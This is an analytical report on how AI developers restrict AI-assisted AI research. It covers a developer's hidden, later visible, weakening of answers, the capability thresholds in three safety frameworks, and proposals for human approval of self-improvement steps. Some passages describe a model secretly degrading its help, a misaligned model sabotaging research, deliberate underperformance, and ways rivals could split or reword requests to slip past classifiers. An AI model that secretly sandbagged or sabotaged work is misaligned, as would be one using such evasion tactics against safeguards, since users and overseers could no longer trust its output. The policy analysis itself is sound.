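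After the reversal, Anthropic also cited national security. A spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said that the United States and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and in the software that makes full use of them. The safeguards are meant to stop adversaries from eroding that edge, for instance by using Claude to optimise their own chips. This gives Anthropic a clearer reason to restrict some customers, but the safeguards also apply to American universities and start-ups.

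### Which models still have the limit

Anthropic has kept the limit on later models. Its October help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* covers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The page describes a "narrow set" of tasks, such as distributed training systems, chip design, and kernels (low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples. The remaining examples fit the national security argument better than the original worry about speeding up AI in general. The summary of Fable 5.1's system card gives only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas, so a reader could easily miss this restriction.

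Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar classifier and falls back to Opus 5, which does not have one, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It is less clear whether Fable 5.2 has the limit. The company's technical documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, did not mention that model in late November.

No other leading developer appears to have announced a classifier that limits help with AI research. Anthropic told Fortune that terms of service against building competing models are standard in the industry, but under a contract term alone, the model can still help until the developer notices a breach.

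The limit works more like a delay than a ban. In June, a user whose request triggered the classifier got an answer from Opus 4.8. By the autumn, the same user could use Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better than Opus 4.8 across the board, for frontier model development without triggering this classifier. If Anthropic continues this way, outsiders will get each level of help some months after the company's own researchers.

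### Secrecy and trust

Ready's main objection was that he would not be able to tell why Claude had given him a bad answer. He had trained models for a small travel website. If Claude gave him poor advice on such a project, the model might have been confused, the problem might have had no solution, or Anthropic might have weakened the answer on purpose. He argued that a developer cannot fully trust a tool that might secretly stop trying to help.

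Secret weakening would also spoil research about the model. A tester who measured how well Fable 5 could do AI research would not know how much of the result came from the model and how much from the hidden limit. Researchers also worried that they had paid for worse answers than they expected, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He could imagine a developer going further and having a model secretly manipulate a workplace it thought was using AI unsafely, though he did not accuse Anthropic of this.

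In its February report, Anthropic lists something similar to the hidden limit, sabotage of research at other large AI developers, as one way a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The hidden limit differed in important ways, because people at Anthropic had chosen it and disclosed that it existed. But a customer who received a deliberately weakened answer could not have told whether the cause was company policy or a model pursuing its own aims. A developer that wants customers to report suspicious behaviour therefore has good reason not to make its models behave suspiciously on purpose.

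Anthropic gave the best reply, which is that a hidden safeguard is harder to evade and can therefore affect fewer people. A rival that does not know which answers are weaker cannot easily find wording that avoids the limit. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because people cannot report a false positive they do not know about, so Anthropic would have had to find such errors by itself.

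Making the limit visible answers most of this objection. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully repair the broken trust. Users now have to trust that there are no other hidden limits. Outsiders could partly check this by testing Fable 5 on pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they mention a frontier model. If the answers within a pair differed in quality and no fallback notice appeared, that would be evidence of a hidden limit.

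Even a visible fallback can be hard to notice. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

### False positives and an unclear boundary

Ready also objected that Anthropic had not clearly distinguished frontier research from ordinary software development. Small companies now train models that rank search results or compare the meanings of texts, and adapt small language models for their own products. Ready has adapted CLIP, a model that connects images with text, for his travel site. CLIP was a frontier research project five years earlier.

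Anthropic can reply that its examples concern the systems needed for very large models, which a travel site does not build. But a classifier works from text, which may not show how many chips the user has, and some of the code that coordinates training on 64 chips is the same as the code for 64,000. Allowing all of this shared code would let some frontier work through, while blocking all of it would stop people who have no chance of building a frontier model.

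Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user may trigger one with text that somebody else wrote. In the apps, the rest of the conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the flagged text remains in the conversation, the classifier may flag it again.

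Such a mistake can also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for requests that this classifier blocks before the model has produced any output. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it applies where the company measured few false positives as of September 2026.

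Most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when it produces few false positives. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of every million requests are real attempts to build a frontier model, and the classifier catches 270 of them. If it also flags one in 1,000 of the other requests, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones, and nearly four out of five flags are mistakes. If it flags only one in 10,000, it blocks about 100, and roughly a quarter of the flags are mistakes. The share of flags that are wrong would therefore be more useful than the total number of false positives, but Anthropic's documentation does not include that share.

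The original estimate of 0.03 percent has a similar problem, because it was a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with training models. If machine-learning work made up 0.3 percent of traffic, the safeguard would have affected up to one in ten of those requests. Lambert was concerned about the small group of users making them, which includes people who study AI and build models outside the largest companies.

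Users can at least complain about limits they can see, and Anthropic says it uses their reports to narrow its classifiers. On launch day or the day after, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the biology classifier wrongly sent the question to Opus 4.8. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. That example concerns a different classifier, but it shows how quickly a company can fix a visible error.

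### Safety or self-interest

Limiting help with building rival models protects Anthropic's business whether or not it makes the world safer. Lambert thought the company had mixed reasonable safety policies with "market entrenchment tactics". He asked why it had not given AI research a visible classifier like those for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's own wording gives critics some support. A heading in the revised system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", and the API documentation defines the restricted category as helping to develop competing AI models. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect only a few hundredths of a percent of traffic, so it had little to lose, and its willingness to impose the limit is weak evidence that safety was the main reason.

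In Anthropic's defence, the February report raised the concern about less careful developers four months before the company released Fable 5. Anthropic was also enforcing an existing rule, since its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. If Anthropic's safeguards are better than those of developers with less advanced models, keeping its lead might reduce risk as well as serve its own interests.

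Anthropic's stated reason for the policy is its worry about developers that lack matching safeguards, but the classifier responds to the subject of a request and does not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. A company with better safeguards than Anthropic's would face the same limit. A policy that followed from this reason would give such a company some way to qualify for full access. Anthropic already does this for other subjects through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which let approved organisations do work that the classifiers would otherwise block. Its help pages list no equivalent for AI development.

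### Jeremy Howard's alternative

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. In a thread that Willison reproduces, he proposed that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He wrote that the frontier would then "by definition" not advance, and that the arrangement would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should first restrict its own use of that model.

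A simple calculation shows how the two policies differ. Measure progress in months of work at the ordinary pace, and suppose the leader starts six months ahead of a single follower. A developer moves at twice the ordinary pace if it uses the best model for research, and at 1.5 times if it uses only the fallback model. Without AI help, it moves at the ordinary pace. Each developer's position is then:

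position = head start + pace × months

| Policy | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the best model | 30 | 24 |
| The leader uses the best model, the follower uses the fallback | 30 | 18 |
| The original leader abstains, the follower uses the best model | 18 | 24 |
| Whoever is ahead abstains | 21 | 21 |

Restricting only the follower doesn't slow the leader, which reaches 30 either way, so the policy fails if the aim is to slow the most advanced AI. The leader's lead also grows from 6 to 12, whereas it would otherwise stay at 6.

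But Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up other developers, and the policy achieves that in this example. Suppose that models become dangerous at a level of 24. The leader reaches that level after nine months under either of the first two policies. The follower reaches it after 12 months with the best model and after 16 with the fallback, so the restriction lengthens the leader's head start from three months to seven. Whether this helps depends largely on how the leader would use the extra four months. A careful leader could find the dangers and develop safeguards before a less careful developer reaches the same level, while a reckless or power-hungry one could make its advantage permanent.

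Howard's "by definition" claim fails for two reasons. First, the leader's staff can still make progress without their best model, so the frontier advances from the first day, though more slowly. Second, followers catch up because they have better AI help. In the example, both developers reach 12 after six months. If the rule binds only the original leader, the follower then overtakes it and advances the frontier at twice the ordinary pace.

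If the rule applies to whichever company is ahead, the two developers keep overtaking each other. Each spends about half its time at the ordinary pace and half at double pace, so the frontier moves at about 1.5 times the ordinary pace. With five evenly matched developers, one would move at the ordinary pace and four at double pace at any moment, raising the average to 1.8 times. Howard's rule therefore slows the frontier less as more companies catch up.

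Howard's rule still slows the frontier more than Anthropic's policy. After a year, the most advanced developer has reached 21 or 24 under Howard's rule, compared with 30 under Anthropic's policy. The rule also prevents one company from building a large lead. Its main drawback is that it helps the developers behind the leader most, regardless of their safeguards, and may let a less careful one take the lead.

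The leading company would also have a strong incentive to get around Howard's rule. It could avoid having the top-ranked model by not releasing its best one. Lambert notes that Fable 5 became available to the public more than two months after its training finished. To work, the rule would have to cover unreleased models, and somebody would have to check what the leading company was doing with them.

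The example probably exaggerates the effect of Anthropic's policy. The classifier covers only a small part of AI research, and a follower can use models from other companies. If one of those models let the follower move at 1.9 times the ordinary pace, it would reach 22.8 after a year, slightly less than the 24 it would reach with the best model. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own. The restriction is therefore likely to matter most to academics, start-ups and other developers that depend on buying access, including some that Anthropic worries about.

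### The case for open access

Howard would prefer to open up AI-assisted research as widely as possible. Lambert argues for this at greater length and goes beyond access to hosted models such as Claude. He wants a strong supply of open-weight models, which people can download, inspect, change and run without the developer's permission. Because the developer doesn't control these copies, it cannot secretly weaken them.

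Lambert argues that one private company will never keep control of a technology this powerful. He expects governments will either take control of it or want it to be open, and he considers the open outcome far safer. He also thinks people outside the leading companies make AI safer by studying it and helping others understand it. Restricting them could weaken some independent checks on the companies' claims, as the limit on Fable 5 did for Kirgis and colleagues.

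However, open access gives the same help to developers with poor safeguards, and in the example above it does not slow progress at the frontier. A smaller lead also gives a careful developer less time to delay a release for testing before a rival reaches the same point. Anthropic can withdraw access to Claude if it discovers a new danger, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

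These arguments are partly about which danger is worse. Someone who mainly fears that a single company will gain too much power has reason to favour open access, even if it speeds up the field, while someone more worried about careless developers has reason to favour limits, even if they protect the leading company. Anthropic is uncertain whether acceleration raises or lowers risk, which makes either view difficult to dismiss.

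### Five ways to treat outside researchers

| Approach | What happens to a flagged request | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weakening | The model gives a worse answer without notice | Rivals find it hard to probe | Users cannot trust answers or report mistakes |
| Visible fallback | A weaker model answers, with a notice | Users get some help and know its source | Users can test different wordings |
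| Refusal | Nobody answers, but the user gets a reason | Test results stay separate from those of weaker models | Harmless work stops |
| Vetted access | Approved users get the full model | Access can depend on safeguards | Somebody has to decide who qualifies |
| No restriction | The full model answers | Research is open to everyone | Careless developers get the same help |

Hidden weakening is the worst of these for most users. Its main advantage is that rivals cannot easily evade it, but they could still compare Fable 5's answers with other models' and use whichever worked best. Ordinary users would be less likely to do this, so the secrecy might hurt them more than the rivals it targeted.

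Whether fallback or refusal is better depends on the user. An engineer with a deadline would usually prefer an answer from Opus to no answer, but a researcher testing Fable 5 would prefer a refusal, because another model's answer could contaminate the results. Anthropic's current system roughly fits this difference, since its apps switch models by default and its API does not. App users can also turn off automatic switching.

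Neither method does much to stop a determined rival, which can divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, use a fallback model for the rest, or go to another developer. A visible limit is most useful when the restricted model is far better than every alternative, and this advantage shrinks with each competitor's release.

Vetted access fits Anthropic's stated concern best. The company could give universities, independent evaluators and developers with strong safeguards full access for AI research, while keeping the limit for everyone else. This would reduce the harm from false positives and let outsiders test what the model can do. But it would suit large organisations better than someone like Ready, who may lack the time or paperwork to apply.

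Anthropic would be judging its own competitors, so it would have a financial reason to find their safeguards inadequate. Competitors would also have to show Anthropic details of their research to prove that their safeguards were adequate. An independent body, such as one of the private verifiers that Ball proposes, could assess applicants and keep those details confidential. It would need to apply the same standard to Anthropic. Otherwise, Anthropic could still use a better model than its rivals without showing that its safeguards were also better.

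## Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 binds its customers, while a developer's promises about its own conduct are mostly in its safety framework. These frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer describes a level of ability, or of observed acceleration, that would be dangerous without more protection, tests its models against that level, and commits in advance to take certain steps if a model reaches it. The commitment has to come first because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to decide that the model is safe enough.

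Thresholds for AI research are harder to test than most. A biology threshold concerns what a model can help a small team do, which testers can try directly. A research threshold may concern how fast a whole company's research progresses when it uses thousands of copies of a model. That pace also depends on staff and chips, and it becomes visible only over months.

### What three developers have promised

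The most detailed rules on AI research are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's current version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google's dates from April 17. OpenAI published a separate document in May to meet new laws in California and the European Union, but the company still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

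| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | High: the model is worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |
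| Evidence | No fixed tests; forecasts count | Tests of the model, or a measured rise in pace | Early-warning tests, expert judgement and Google's own record of speeding up research |
| What crossing requires | Security projects, monitored logs of development, alignment tests, stronger attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Better protection against theft, and a safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |
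| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

The companies would respond to very different amounts of acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI would reach its Critical threshold only if a step between generations that took about five months in 2024 repeatedly took about four weeks. Google gives no number, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 1.4-fold or a twofold speed-up would be "substantial".

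The frameworks also differ on when their requirements apply. OpenAI requires safeguards against Critical risks while a model is still in development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Google requires its governance body to accept the remaining risk before a public release or a high-risk internal deployment, but not before further development. Its security rules do cover development. For the acceleration level, Google recommends protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at the third level of a security scale from the think tank RAND. For full automation, it recommends the fourth level, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt this standard.

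Anthropic lists research and monitoring steps it would take if a threshold were crossed, none of which would stop a training run. The company would start ambitious projects to protect its systems against the best-funded attackers. It would also log all critical development work in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its own testers would have to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes together.

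Each company judges its own models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomes several of the April changes but calls the new governance section thin, with limited external accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, must also approve a decision to go ahead if it rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create most of the risk.

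Most of the world's AI developers have made no such commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. None of the twelve was Chinese, and some had no threshold for AI research. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### How Anthropic's doubling rule works

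Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and gives an example using effective compute. If training compute triples in an ordinary year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. A year at double the rate would multiply effective compute by nine twice, for 81-fold growth.

Because growth compounds, a small difference in pace makes a larger difference in the result. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the ordinary pace, which gives 65-fold growth in the same example. That is a fifth less than the 81-fold growth from a doubled pace, although the pace is only 5 percent lower.

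The new pace has to be double each of two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second baseline prevents the company from comparing a good year with an unusually slow one, but it also makes the rule harder to meet. If Anthropic's models ordinarily gained 15 points a year on its capabilities index, doubling that would mean 30, and the recent trend of about 29 would fall just short. If the fastest three generations had gained 18 points a year (an invented figure), the company would need 36.

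It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues. Plausibility is a low standard, but a sensible one, because a company could rarely prove the cause, as the dispute over METR's 80 percent figure shows.

In July, Anthropic excluded from the rule the case where AI only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown may continue to offset AI's help, and progress would then stay level instead of accelerating.

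The exclusion makes sense if the danger is runaway speed, but less so if the danger is loss of oversight, because a company in this position could depend on AI for half of its progress and have few people who still understood the work. Anthropic's other criterion, the replacement of its whole research staff, would cover only the extreme case of that problem.

### From AI R&D-4 to the present policy

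Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level if it could cause a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with its own aims and explained how the company had reduced them.

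On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this uncertainty, it published a report on how Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, similar to the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

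Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped AI R&D-4. The automation threshold rose from automating the work of a single junior researcher to automating that of the entire research staff. Anthropic moved its concern about sabotage to a separate threshold for models with wide access to sensitive systems and a moderate ability to deceive, which a model can cross even if it is not very capable at research. The company promises to report on that risk regularly. The new policy therefore keeps the concern behind AI R&D-4 but removes a research threshold that Anthropic could no longer confidently say its models were below.

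Anthropic has since revised the wording of the new threshold twice. The first version referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers could take this to mean that researchers' productivity had doubled, which is a much smaller change, so in April the company specified that it meant the pace of progress. The July revision added the exclusion described above. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also changed its threshold for novel weapons, which once covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new definition.

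A company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has made a weaker promise than the word "threshold" suggests. There is still a good case for revising thresholds, since nobody in 2023 knew how to define automated research, and Anthropic publishes each change with a reason.

#### The dropped promise to pause

The larger change in February was to Anthropic's commitment, in earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

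Anthropic gave up the promise because it thought that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Pachocki's reason for staying at the frontier is much the same. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

A duty to delay remains in two cases:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
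- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match their precautions, and delay until it does.

Most people worry about a case between these, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. It says that it would strongly consider a pause even where it has no duty to delay. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right, though a company always has that freedom.

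*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, cautiously defends the change. The Centre's analysts think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models every three to six months. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Whether the old promise was worth keeping depends on whether Anthropic would have honoured it under pressure. If so, it was one of the few things in the industry that could have stopped a training run.

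### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May, with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the case for it inadequate. Besides its objections to the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated, which the doubling rule is meant to catch.

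With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Later evidence reassured it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research. That kind of reassurance comes only after a model has been in use for months.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and found no sustained doubling in the pace of research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in its August Risk Report, which covered models up to July 15, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Anthropic also had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, though it was not slowing its overall development work. It said publicly that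 AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. The Next Web adds that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer showed improvement because its models had reached the top of the scale.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up of 2025 had causes other than AI, but it thought its models had been a key reason the faster trend continued. A reader could apply the doubling rule to these facts and reach either answer. If something else raised the pace and AI keeps it from falling back, AI is necessary to the faster progress but did not cause the original rise. The July exclusion covers a similar case, in which AI holds the pace steady.

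In September, Anthropic judged the research risk from its next model, Mythos 5.1, to be low. It found that the model was well below the level of the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". The second finding offers limited reassurance, because the trend was already close to a doubling of that pace.

Outside testing for that decision was limited. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed all of this, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's, but they were not an independent measurement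 of how fast the company was progressing.

#### Two weeks in November

In its first filing for its stock-market listing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had occurred before. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal measurements and what it expected from its next models. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) ("Anthropic Warns: AI Recursive Self-Improvement Is Close at Hand") reports that no current model had met the threshold at that point.

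Three days later, METR published its second review, which covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

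METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from Anthropic's private figures, but its analyses of the company's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so it is unclear whether the true figure is above 2. A precise threshold is useful for deciding in advance what to do, but when estimates vary this much, whether a developer near the threshold has crossed it depends on who is judging.

On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had determined that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research, which the rule allows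 Anthropic to count.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and it promised further reports.

#### What the finding requires

Anthropic now has to complete the ambitious security projects it had launched by April. It also has to monitor its internal development comprehensively and submit its Risk Reports to outside review.

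The policy is less clear about whether a full outside review is currently required. Anthropic must obtain one whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has found that its rate of progress meets the threshold but that its newest model does not. Read narrowly, the requirement would not apply to any model in use. The trust can ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not asked for a review of the August report, and he thinks it should ask for one next time.

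The duty to delay has a similar gap. It applies to models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the November finding could trigger it, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Such evidence is hard to find because OpenAI reported in September that it had built an automated research intern. Anthropic can therefore cross its most important threshold for AI research without slowing down or breaking its policy.

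According to IT之家, Anthropic told investors that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible, and that it may revise its policy to keep people in control of development. Such a rule would depend on how control is defined, not on measuring the pace of progress. A person who approves a thousand decisions a day without understanding them might meet a weak definition.

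### OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI's framework has had its clearest test in cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models at High, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its newest work. It did not wait for proof that the model had them. This standard takes effect much earlier than one that requires confirmation, and OpenAI could also apply it to AI research.

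OpenAI's research thresholds are harder to apply. The High level describes an effect like giving each researcher an assistant as capable as a strong mid-career engineer. OpenAI's agents already do more work than its human researchers, which resembles that effect, but they still often need human help on longer tasks, and such an engineer would need less. The Critical level is further away. It requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, and even a company that moved twice as fast would be well short of that.

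*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" would differ from today's models, which already beat people at narrow tasks, or defines which safeguards would be good enough for the Critical threshold. It also points out that, according to the system card for GPT-5.5, nobody outside OpenAI tested the model for self-improvement. Several organisations, including British and American government institutes, tested its abilities in biology or cybersecurity, and Apollo Research tested whether it would deliberately underperform. Outside testing matters more for self-improvement than for biology, because OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a model that speeds up its research.

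Google does not appear to have reported crossing either of its research thresholds by autumn 2026, when Gemini 4 was its strongest model. The evidence is indirect. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by late 2027. That forecast, which drew on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, would make little sense if Google had already reported a crossing.

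That forecast is strikingly low compared with Anthropic's finding of November 10. Google's models may contribute less to its research than Anthropic's do, or Google may take "substantially accelerating" to mean more than a doubling. The companies use different scales, so their findings cannot show which explanation is right.

### Whether the warning comes in time

A rule based on the pace of progress can detect an acceleration only after a delay. Suppose that a company's models normally gain 1.25 points a month on a capabilities index, and that the pace then doubles to 2.5. If a gap of less than 6 points from the old trend could be chance, the company needs almost five months to be sure that the pace has changed. By then, its models have gained as much as they would have in almost ten months at the old pace. The scores also lag behind the company's research, because a model has to be trained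 and tested before it has a score.

Publishing an assessment also takes time. METR's judgement that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July 15 appeared sixteen weeks later, on November 5. At twice the old pace, a developer would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. If research were fully automated and gains compounded as quickly as Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply, a four-month delay would take up nearly a quarter of the time needed for the pace to rise tenfold.

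Google's acceleration level has this problem by definition, because a model reaches it only after Google has used the model to speed up progress. To address this, Google sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to warn that a model may reach the acceleration level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google examines how close it is and prepares a response. Google can move the alert threshold if progress gets faster or if it decides that the model is still far from danger, so the warning depends on Google's judgement.

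Anthropic addresses this by letting its expectations count towards the threshold. This worked as intended on November 10, when Anthropic declared the threshold met before it judged that any model had met it. A company that wanted to avoid the finding could have waited, on the grounds that it had not judged Mythos 5.2 to meet the threshold. The filing may have encouraged early disclosure, because a company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it hides a known risk. IT之家 notes that sceptics also see such filings as promotion.

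Thresholds based on expectations are harder for outsiders to dispute than those based on benchmark trends, because only the company holds the evidence behind a forecast about unreleased models. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. It declared the threshold met in November, but it also had the discretion not to.

METR's reviews suggest another reason not to dismiss late measurements. METR thought that the threshold had plausibly been crossed and that the risk was still low. If a threshold is far enough below the point of danger, a company can notice several months late that it has been crossed and still have time to act. The margin needed depends on whether the gains compound, which nobody knows. Anthropic's policy suggests that lower, more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible, but the July version contains none for AI research. One could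 be based on the share of research that models complete with only high-level supervision, which Anthropic already measures and can check without waiting for a new model.

An earlier warning would still change little if developers didn't have to stop anything when it came. Of the three frameworks, OpenAI's most clearly requires safeguards before development continues. Under its measure of pace, that requirement takes effect only after progress has become five times as fast.

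## Limiting developers' own use, and slowing together

A developer can limit its own use of AI in research before a threshold is reached. It could have people approve important steps, reserve computing power for safety work, keep new models out of research for a time, publish how fast it is moving, or let outsiders observe its work. A company that does this alone mostly slows its own work or reveals information about itself. Slowing the whole field would require its rivals to do the same, and each company would need some way to check on the others.

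Any limit must distinguish ordinary development from the kind that calls for more caution. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that has begun researching the question with an $875,000 grant, points out that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the institute's Krystal Jackson asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. The danger depends on how a model is set up as well as on its ability. A model that speeds up a program on request poses less risk than the same model choosing experiments, editing its successor's training data and grading the results.

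*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI Starts Building Itself", July 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, proposes a scale with five levels:

| What AI does in research | What the commentary would require |
|---|---|
| Helps with ordinary tasks | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| Forms hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside tests |
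| Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development; the strictest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

In August, Anthropic's models completed 26 percent of its research with only high-level supervision, which would probably put the company at the third level, moving towards the fourth. But a company can work at several levels on the same day, and "most of the research process" is as hard to measure as the thresholds in developers' own frameworks.

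### Human approval of key research steps

Under an approval rule, agents can do the work, but a person must approve certain steps first. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, proposed in Beijing that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Huxiu commentary calls for human approval of all major changes and for dividing the work so that no single system proposes a change, makes it and judges the result. Anthropic has told investors only that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight.

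Approval makes most sense for steps that are hard to reverse or could weaken later checks. Examples include starting a large training run, changing which answers are rewarded in training, replacing the model that monitors other models, and giving agents access to a new system.

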